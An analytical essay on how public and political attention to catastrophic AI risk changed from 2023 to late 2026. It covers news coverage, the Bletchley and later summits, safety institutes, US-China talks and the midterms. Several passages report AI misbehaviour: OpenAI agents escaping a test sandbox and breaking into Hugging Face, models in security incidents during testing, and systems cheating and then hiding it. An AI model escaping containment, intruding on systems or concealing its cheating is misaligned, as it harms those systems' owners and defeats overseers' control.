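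Later findings are mostly consistent with this. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the premises of the complaint that existential risk distracts from immediate problems. It finds the complaint largely unsupported, because attention to those problems had not fallen and had sometimes grown. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

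A reader can worry about both extinction and present harms, but a Senate hearing lasts only a few hours and an official can draft only so many rules. Neither the experiment nor the search data can show how legislators and funders would have used their time if nobody had mentioned extinction. Critics of present harms might have gained even more attention in that case. But people kept searching for "AI ethics" that year while losing interest in existential risk, which does not fit the strong version of the complaint, that extinction was taking over the whole conversation.

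This is awkward for both the strategists and their critics. AI and its ordinary harms stayed in the news through the autumn of 2023, which could suggest that the spring's concern had lasted. By Grunewald's measure, attention to catastrophic risk, which the strategists cared about most, had faded, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict.

### Coverage since 2023

The longest series comes from The Wall Street Journal. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 of its articles and found that the share about AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, increasing especially sharply after 2022. The newspaper kept covering the subject after the excitement of 2023 had passed.

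Shen counted any article with at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk, which included words such as "fear" and "crisis", so an article about nervous investors that mentioned a chatbot would qualify. Shen used software to sort the articles into 18 topics and read 20 from each. In four topics, fewer than five of the 20 discussed a harm from AI. When Shen matched the other 14 topics to a standard catalogue of AI risks, the category for AI safety and system failures got no weight. The newspaper wrote about extinction, and one headline in the sample is about a "Godfather of AI" who fears it, but such articles were too few or not distinctive enough to form their own topic.

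Shen also found that one series, labelled "misinformation", peaked mostly when governments acted, such as when the European Union passed its AI Act or when companies made their voluntary commitments. News coverage and government action are therefore not independent signs of a shift.

Search data for later years are harder to trust. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a LessWrong thread, reports that Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025 and stayed high until they dropped back on 2 August. A change in how Google counted searches seems at least as likely a cause as the European consultation on high-risk AI that was suggested, which doesn't explain the overnight drop.

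By the spring of 2026, people seemed to be talking less about AI catastrophe. That March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This description was an impression, not a count, and it was out of date within six months.

In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had more than 110 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Within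 roughly two days of Coxon's post, Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, called the risk "scary as hell".

This was very probably a bigger moment than anything in 2023, but these figures can't prove it. Lichtenberg gives no view count for Hinton's departure, and views of a post can't be compared directly with numbers of newspaper articles. The view count also doesn't show how many people saw the post, since one account can view it several times.

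Lichtenberg attributes little of the difference to Coxon's argument, which more senior people had been making for years. Polls had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so the warning reached a public that already disliked the industry. He also describes an availability cascade, a term used by the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one. The size of a spike in coverage therefore doesn't show whether a warning is correct, and it is only weak evidence of how many people had thought about the warning and agreed.

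A spike in stories about human extinction shows that editors think readers will want them and that the newspaper won't look foolish for running them. That supports Wasil's point that people could speak about the danger with less fear of seeming weird. The spike doesn't show that editors believe the stories or that legislators will act on them.

The count doesn't show which side an article takes. Five days after the Axios story, The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), which revived the 2023 complaint, with data centres and AI weapons as the neglected harms. A search for articles about the AI apocalypse would count it alongside the warnings it criticises.

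## What did the summit and its guest list show?

Rishi Sunak's government announced an AI Safety Summit in June 2023 and held it on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Matthew Barnett counted the summit among his signs of a serious response on the day it opened, before anyone knew what it would produce. But the summit's subject was already public, which explains much of the strategists' excitement.

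In its introduction to the summit, the UK government named two kinds of risk for discussion, misuse (such as using AI to help carry out a biological attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. On the first day, the guests split into eight roundtables, four of them about risks. Three of these, on misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control, related to catastrophic risk. The fourth covered issues such as elections, crime and inequality.

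The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the summaries from all eight roundtables. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. According to its summary, existing models posed no existential risk, but there was too little evidence to rule out that risk from future models. The summary therefore suggests that it might be suitable to restrict some frontier development, with "potentially even a pause" in parts of it. In May, Senator Blumenthal had compared a pause to sticking one's head in the sand. The summary also shows that Greg Colbourn was at least partly wrong when he complained that the summit had not considered a moratorium.

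Still, no government had to defend that sentence. Britain published the summaries as chair of the summit and said they were not its own policy. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment*, Ana Valdivia of the Oxford Internet Institute said the summaries made a strong case for regulating AI in Britain, but Sunak had promised a week earlier not to rush to regulate.

### The guests

The official guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries.

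| Group | Entries | Some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, besides the host | 27 | United States, China, India, France, Japan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission, OECD |
| Industry | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent, Palantir, Sony |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences, RAND, Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League |

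At least nine organizations on the guest list came from the small community of AI risk strategists. They included the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The list also included GovAI, the Alignment Research Center, Apollo Research, Conjecture, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field. Their invitations were a real change from seven months earlier, when a White House spokeswoman laughed at a question about extinction.

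The host chose the guests, however, so the list mostly shows what Sunak's organisers wanted. One of them, Matt Clifford, wrote that there would be about 100 places and that the only companies attending would be those "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN (2023). The final list also included Sony, Salesforce and Palantir, none of which fitted that description very well.

LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023) reported that Joe Biden and Emmanuel Macron did not attend, though Biden sent his vice president, Kamala Harris. The law firm Allen & Overy noted that no regulators were present. The guest list also included no trade unions, which were among the loudest objectors.

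Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International and the American and British union federations among the signatories. They objected to a "closed door event" that focused on remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They also objected that the companies building the riskiest systems were helping to shape the rules.

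The complaint about unions was fair, but the one about critics in general was weaker, because the AI Now Institute and Mozilla signed the letter and both appear on the guest list.

### "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, on the first day. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined them only in October 2024. In a sentence that strategists quoted, the declaration's fourth paragraph acknowledges the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

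The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm changed little during two weeks of negotiation. A draft quoted by Fortune (2023) referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities". Diplomats changed "significant" to "serious" and "dangerous" to "significant", but kept "catastrophic", which Britain had pushed for.

The governments did not estimate the probability of the harm, and they mentioned neither extinction nor an AI takeover. They came closest with "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and in the declaration's preceding paragraph they called fairness, bias and privacy "critically important". The declaration as a whole is therefore less focused on catastrophe than its sentence about catastrophic harm suggests.

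The countries bound themselves to very little. They resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, and build their own policies, which could differ by country. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total, once in a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". In the text they set no budget or penalty and appointed nobody to check on progress. Their plan to meet again in 2024 was the easiest part for an outsider to verify, but they said only that they looked forward to it.

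The UK government wrote afterwards that the Declaration "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared understanding of the risks. This was a weak commitment, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in the spring that the campaign might be succeeding too soon, was still pleased. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he saw international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm if nobody made safety a priority.

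The American, Chinese, Indian and Saudi governments all agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that understanding AI's dangers was urgent. This was new, and it gave officials well beyond Britain a text to cite. But the Declaration required almost nothing of the governments that signed it.

### A shorter list on the second day

On 2 November a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, along with ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It does not list China, Alibaba or Tencent.

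The governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure outsiders tested new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. They planned to invest in their own testing and to share results where they safely could. Britain's contribution was to launch its AI Safety Institute, whose first goal was to be ready for the next generation of models. Only ten countries supported letting officials inspect models, down from the 28 that had agreed a danger existed.

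Even this was only a plan, and the companies could refuse. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big laboratories had still not given the British institute access to models before release. Access improved later that year, though it remained voluntary. Anthropic let the institute test a new version of its Claude model before launch, and the British and American institutes jointly tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such testing takes up a company's time and risks an embarrassing result, so allowing it is a better sign of commitment than attending the Bletchley summit.

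### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The summits after Bletchley drew more countries but moved steadily away from catastrophic risk, which suggests that Bletchley did not mark a lasting shift.

| Summit | Official name | Who endorsed the joint statement | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | New Zealand, until 2024 |
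| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, including China | United States and Britain |
| Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China | – |

The Seoul summit continued this work, though the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, such as when it could evade human oversight or help someone make biological weapons. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish their own thresholds before the next summit, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This went well beyond what seven companies had promised the White House in July 2023, but each company would set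 its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them.

In Paris, Macron wanted investment. The joint statement dealt with inclusive and sustainable AI and omitted the ministers' thresholds. J.D. Vance, the American vice president, told the audience that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain refused to sign partly because the text had too little on national security, so its refusal should not be read as a loss of interest in the danger. The Delhi summit focused on spreading AI's benefits and giving poorer countries access to it, and its commitments were voluntary.

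Each summit's subject depended on its host. The first was about frontier risk because Sunak cared about it, but later hosts had other priorities and no duty to keep his. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Bletchley had brought long-term risk to the forefront of the discussion. By the Paris summit, long-term risk was no longer at the forefront.

### The institute that Britain paid for

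The British institute fared better than the summits. It grew out of Sunak's £100 million taskforce, which had hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff, and few other governments had funded anything similar.

Labour ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new remit was ambiguous, although many people took the loss of the word "safety" as a retreat. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Apart from fraud and child abuse, that list was closer to catastrophic risk than the old one. The institute also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for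 alignment research with several partners.

By the autumn of 2026, the AI Security Institute was serving its third prime minister. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, a co-founder of GovAI, would also advise a new government AI taskforce on security. In October the government promised the institute an additional £120 million and set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute's £120 million increase alone is larger, in nominal terms, than the sum Sunak started with. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day.

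Money that arrived three years later, under a different party, is very hard to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT, but the concern of 2023 did not necessarily produce it. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, and ministers justified the spending by the need to protect infrastructure and businesses from cyber and biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the spending as part of a package that was also meant to help British AI firms grow. Because of the 2023 taskforce, Britain by then had an organisation to give the money to, with staff who already knew how to test models.

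The AI Security Institute remains easy to dismantle because Parliament has not passed a law that requires it to exist. It describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department, and a minister could shrink or redirect it without a vote. In 2026 it compared the hacking abilities of AI models and found that the latest open models from China performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That comparison is useful to governments, which have worried about cyberattacks for decades.

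### America's smaller institute

The United States announced its own safety institute during the summit. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, and a similar amount for 2026, after the Trump administration had turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On those figures, the British institute had several times as much money as the American one, although most of the leading laboratories are in the United States.

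When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name in June 2025, he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre's new tasks included testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, mainly Chinese ones. The centre survived even though the president had revoked the order behind much of its work, which suggests that officials found the testing useful. But the order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency, not the centre, the job of deciding which models needed special treatment.

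### Bengio's report

Governments at Bletchley also backed a scientific report on frontier AI, which Yoshua Bengio would lead. The UK government said a diverse group of academics would support him and a panel with representatives from the participating countries would advise. Of the summit's lasting results, the report required the least of governments and may have been the closest to the summit's subject.

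An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. The report covers misuse and loss of control alongside harms such as bias and job losses, sets out where experts disagree, and recommends no particular policies. So governments continued to receive assessments of loss of control after their leaders had stopped holding summits about it. The United States backed the first full report but not the second.

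By September 2026, Bengio was also co-chairing a United Nations scientific panel. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that he told the Security Council the aim was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". A day later, Xi Jinping, standing beside Donald Trump at the White House, said AI must always be "under human control".

### China, from Bletchley to Shenzhen

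Of Sunak's 2023 invitations, only the one to China caused him political trouble. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, publicly asked him to withdraw it, and others in his party were unhappy. He argued that a serious strategy for AI had to engage all the leading AI powers. The Chinese government attended, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on leaps in capability. The roundtable's summary included a warning that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it turns out to be dangerous.

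By signing the Declaration, China showed that it would accept the word "catastrophic" in a text it had not written. The testing plan did not include China, so the signature was not evidence that China would let anyone test a Chinese model.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's commerce ministry nevertheless described a September 2026 meeting in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry may have meant the first of a new series.

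At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear what kind of incident would count or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News, but analysts valued the working groups it created (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

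The two sides published different names for the dialogue they had agreed to hold. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese State Council's version, which calls it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is trivial, but it suggests they may struggle to agree on what counts as an "incident".

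Trump had deliberately promised nothing. He told the UN General Assembly that week that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In July China had launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China also wanted looser American controls on chips.

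*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. China had been left out of something similar at Bletchley. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

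Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He told CNBC that competition between the two countries would not affect this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work. As Bessent described it, the agreement covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement.

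That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and those limits cost American firms sales. Judging by what each side was willing to give up, the United States was much more committed to staying ahead of China than to working with China to manage the danger.

Bletchley probably deserves little credit for these talks. Trump's officials had no loyalty to Sunak's summit, and the talks followed a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. Still, the channel is more specific than anything China accepted in 2023. Using it would be much harder than setting it up, because a government would have to tell its main rival that one of its own AI systems had gone badly wrong.

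## How have the 2023 readings held up by the end of 2026?

By December 2026, American politicians could talk about AI catastrophe more easily than at any time in 2023. The AI risk strategists who expected acceptance to grow turned out to be right, though they would have looked wrong as recently as spring 2026. Their predictions about the law are harder to judge, because Congress had serious bills on the most powerful AI models but had not enacted any of them.

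### The predictions so far

| Prediction or fear, 2023 | Who | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The labs would not slow down over the next year | Habryka | Right |
| The 2024 election would poison discussion | A LessWrong commenter | Mostly wrong |
| A mainstream movement would soon eclipse LessWrong and the EA Forum | Colbourn | Partly right, but not soon |
| AI risk was a "semi-mainstream political issue" and would stay one | JWS | Right so far, after a lull |
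| Officials would delay, weaken or divert action | Durland | Right so far about Congress |
| Substantial regulation would come by default | Barnett | Unsettled, with no date attached |
| America would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception in AI models before 2035 (60–90%) | Barnett | Not yet due |
| The debate "may well be 'lost' again in 5 years" | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Not due until 2028 |

Voters did not divide as expected, though the fear about the 2024 election was reasonable. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 17% of Trump's voters, and the same share of Harris's, thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity.

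Acceptance didn't grow steadily. In March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that people had "just stopped talking about the end of the world", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning would have looked more accurate than JWS's confidence. But the lull was mostly a fall in salience. People could still discuss the subject safely, though they mostly chose not to. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a book in 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and respectable people had endorsed it.

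Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the fuss might look silly by 2028, and that could still happen. It looked unlikely at the end of 2026, after AI systems had attacked another company, but the subject can change a lot in eighteen months.

Barnett's general claim about regulation is hard to disprove because he gave it no deadline. Until the summer of 2026, federal policy mostly moved away from what he predicted. Trump revoked Biden's order, and Congress came close to stopping the states from regulating. Even after that summer, Congress's record fit Harrison Durland's fear of delay better than Barnett's claim. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

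Barnett's expectation that rules would tighten as AI improved and fears grew has held up well. California's 2025 law and the federal bills of late 2026 fit it. His numerical forecast is still unresolved because California's law doesn't require companies to test for deception.

### The escape that people remembered

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident nearly settled an old argument between Marius Hobbhahn, who expected people to forget such an escape within days, and Stefan Schubert, who disagreed.

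Schubert was right, at least about people with power. According to Lichtenberg, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter that month asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the main House bill. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

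On 25 July, Chris Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the break-in had "blown the Overton Window right open". He warned readers not to expect this to last, since it "certainly didn't after the launch of ChatGPT", and said nobody knew how many more chances there would be. He was describing a temporary opportunity, which is closer to Kingdon's policy window than to Overton's. In that sense he was right about 2023, because public attention to catastrophe had faded by autumn that year.

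The replies to Leong were anecdotal and mixed. Toby Tremlett said this was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another commenter said people on Reddit would support almost any rule against data centres but treated anyone who believed the Hugging Face story as a dupe of AI marketing. If those Reddit users were typical, the incident persuaded officials and journalists more than the public, and popular anger at AI companies involved little fear of their products.

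The same commenter pointed to the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Lieu had wanted a dedicated AI agency in March 2023, and he now had a Republican partner and a much more specific proposal.

### Elmore and the Berkeley experts

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, written in June 2026, shortly before the break-in, Holly Elmore recalled what AI safety experts in Berkeley told her when she started organising the campaign group PauseAI US. They said a pause was nearly impossible, technically and politically, because voters didn't care enough, extinction was too "weird" for a mass movement, and politicians wouldn't risk supporting a pause. She thinks events have proved them wrong.

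She has a strong case on the weirdness of the subject. Mitt Romney, a former senator and Republican presidential candidate, had just called extinction risk from AI "our highest and most urgent national priority". He no longer needed votes when he said this, but he had also written a bill on AI safety in 2024, while still in the Senate.

Elmore's case on salience is weaker. She says Americans now rank AI danger above abortion and guns, but Gallup's July poll put the category closest to AI below abortion and not clearly above guns. AI did rank above gun policy in a New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states that autumn, though fewer than 1% of voters named AI.

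Elmore also cites the White House's use of export controls that June to shut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's new model, and calls this a partial pause. This drastic order showed that the government was willing to interfere with a leading AI company. But the pause letter was about training, and the order did not stop Anthropic from training its next model. No government had imposed a pause on training by December 2026, so the experts' main prediction still stood.

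We have only Elmore's memory of what those experts said, and her own essay, which is about how people forget their old opinions, gives a reason to be careful with it. She argues that most people see themselves as slightly ahead of their time, and so assume they always held whatever view has since won. Many who now support gay marriage have forgotten how they felt about it in 2000. If she is right, politicians will soon believe they always worried about AI, and the predictions people wrote down in 2023 will be better evidence than anyone's recollections.

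### Did better AI move the window, or did advocates?

The cause of the shift affects how long it will last. Attention should return with each new advance if it came from visible progress in AI, but it may fade if it came from advocacy and the advocates stop.

Barnett's post credited the language models. In a comment on the post, Ulrik Horn supported the case for advocacy with a ranking that placed two institutes worried about existential risk above the much older Chatham House on AI. Horn had not looked closely at how the ranking worked, and Siebe Rozendal advised against relying on it.

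On LessWrong, one commenter told Barnett that governments had not acted by themselves and that people in AI safety had put in a huge amount of work. Another suggested looking at places where people in AI safety had little influence. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and required companies to test generative AI, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act before most politicians had heard of existential risk. This suggests that governments would have regulated AI anyway. But the second commenter also thought that parts of Biden's order plainly reflected fears of catastrophe, and that without people in AI safety the order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

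The argument returned in 2025 in the comments under *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a LessWrong post urging employees of AI companies to speak out for a ban on building artificial general intelligence. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind argued that quiet influence from inside institutions achieves little, because almost everyone is watching what everyone else says, and said that the shift after ChatGPT had "swept away" the insiders' approach in Washington. Someone replied that this was a poor example of what speaking out can do, because ChatGPT had changed minds by showing people what AI could do. They thought a change that resulted from the pause letter or the extinction statement would be better evidence, but didn't know how much had changed because of either.

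The reply also raised an intermediate possibility, which is that officials didn't know so many experts were worried until the letters were published. If so, a letter could work as news, without anyone needing courage to act on it, but a second letter would be less effective unless it had new and surprising names on it.

Soares (2025) puts more weight on courage. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official at which the other guests, urged to speak their minds, said only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied by expressing a fear of superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reports that he and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals about their book before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

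This is good evidence that some important people were ready for a blunt message in 2025, but it doesn't show what had made them ready. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment on the book, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. Soares concedes in a footnote that what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. A commenter attributed the change in Washington almost entirely to better AI. Soares answered that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that stories of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had persuaded people at least as much as new abilities had.

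Events from 2023 to 2026 offer three rough tests of these readings. The first is Senator Blumenthal's change of tone between the hearings of May and July 2023. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in those ten weeks, but the extinction statement came out. This suggests that experts' warnings, rather than better models, explain the change, at least in Blumenthal's case.

Neither explanation fits the long lull well. AI improved enormously between 2024 and early 2026, and advocates kept working throughout, yet the public talked less about catastrophe. Steady progress and steady campaigning therefore don't seem to be enough to hold people's attention. When an AI system did something alarming in the real world, people quickly paid attention.

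The third test is how the public received similar warnings. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a hundredth of the views of Jacob Coxon's similar warning in September. Differences in what they said can't explain most of that gap. The Hugging Face attack and a summer of anger about data centres, which came between the two warnings, may have contributed, though luck also has a large effect on what spreads online.

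Events probably determined when politicians paid attention, and advocates probably had more influence over what those politicians then wrote. A better test would compare congressional offices that advocates had briefed before July 2026 with similar offices they had not briefed, to see which ones responded to the break-in and what they proposed. The advocates could run this test themselves, since they know which offices they visited.

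If this explanation is right, attention to AI catastrophe will probably keep returning and fading. Barnett's advice to put less effort into campaigning and more into well-designed rules then looks partly right, because a good draft matters most when an incident makes officials want one. But the people who write these drafts also need funding in the years when attention is low.

### Coxon's September

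Coxon's post drew support from colleagues still at Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher had said it would be a shock if even fifty lab employees publicly asked for every company, including their own, to be shut down. Hubinger's statement and the July letter didn't go that far, but they went a long way toward it. The employees who spoke out had salaries and colleagues to consider, so they risked more than the heads of the labs did by signing one sentence in 2023.

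The politicians risked less. Ted Cruz gave up nothing by calling the danger "scary as hell". But he had asked Elon Musk about killer robots rather dismissively in January 2025, and a change of tone from an opponent of regulation is more informative than another speech by Blumenthal.

Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. This is the clearest shift in the Overton window as Overton defined it, because a pause is a policy, and it was outside the window at the 2023 Senate hearings. Sanders often supports things that few colleagues will vote for, so the bill shows that a senator could propose a pause, but not that the Senate would consider passing one.

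Congress did not act. The largest burst of attention yet came when it was least able to respond. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for legislation before the midterms was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying.

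### How much did AI matter in the midterms?

*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a campaign advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, ten years after Hillary Clinton's staff dreaded any mention of robots. Somebody running a campaign had decided that the warning would win votes, or at least not lose them.

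That advertisement was unusual. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies used messages about holding technology companies to account, and cited some estimates that put the spending at about $60 million. It found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, and it compares races with advertisements, but the growth is too large for either problem to explain. The messages were usually about data centres, the cost of living and corruption, and only some campaigns warned of AI's dangers.

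Analysts disagreed about what this achieved. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centres helped Democrats win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the party's success at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), however, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, take a middle position, that AI was connected to issues that did decide votes, including the economy and distrust of the wealthy.

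They agree more than their headlines suggest, and the election results can't settle the matter because Democrats won almost everywhere, so anything they campaigned on looks successful. To isolate the effect of campaigning on AI, an analyst would need to compare similar districts where one Democrat campaigned on it and another did not, and see how far each ran ahead of the party's usual vote.

Campaign spending is no easier to interpret. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million supporting or opposing AI in races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, whose donors included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation. Public First, which received significant funding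 from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, but so did most Republicans backed by either network, which suggests that voters were rejecting the party more than the networks' money. In the year's biggest fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so both networks could call the result a success or a failure.

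The industry's spending is better evidence of commitment than its results are. Leading the Future started with around $100 million in August 2025, and nothing comparable had existed in 2023. Investors don't usually spend that much to stop regulation they consider impossible.

### Stronger evidence, or just more of it?

Much of the evidence from 2026 is the same kind as in 2023, but there is more of it. Senators expressed alarm, polls found the public worried, and an expert's warning spread quickly. These signals were no more independent of one another than before, since many followed from the Hugging Face attack or from anger about data centres.

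| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the attention | A new product and warnings from experts | An attack by AI agents and warnings from company staff |
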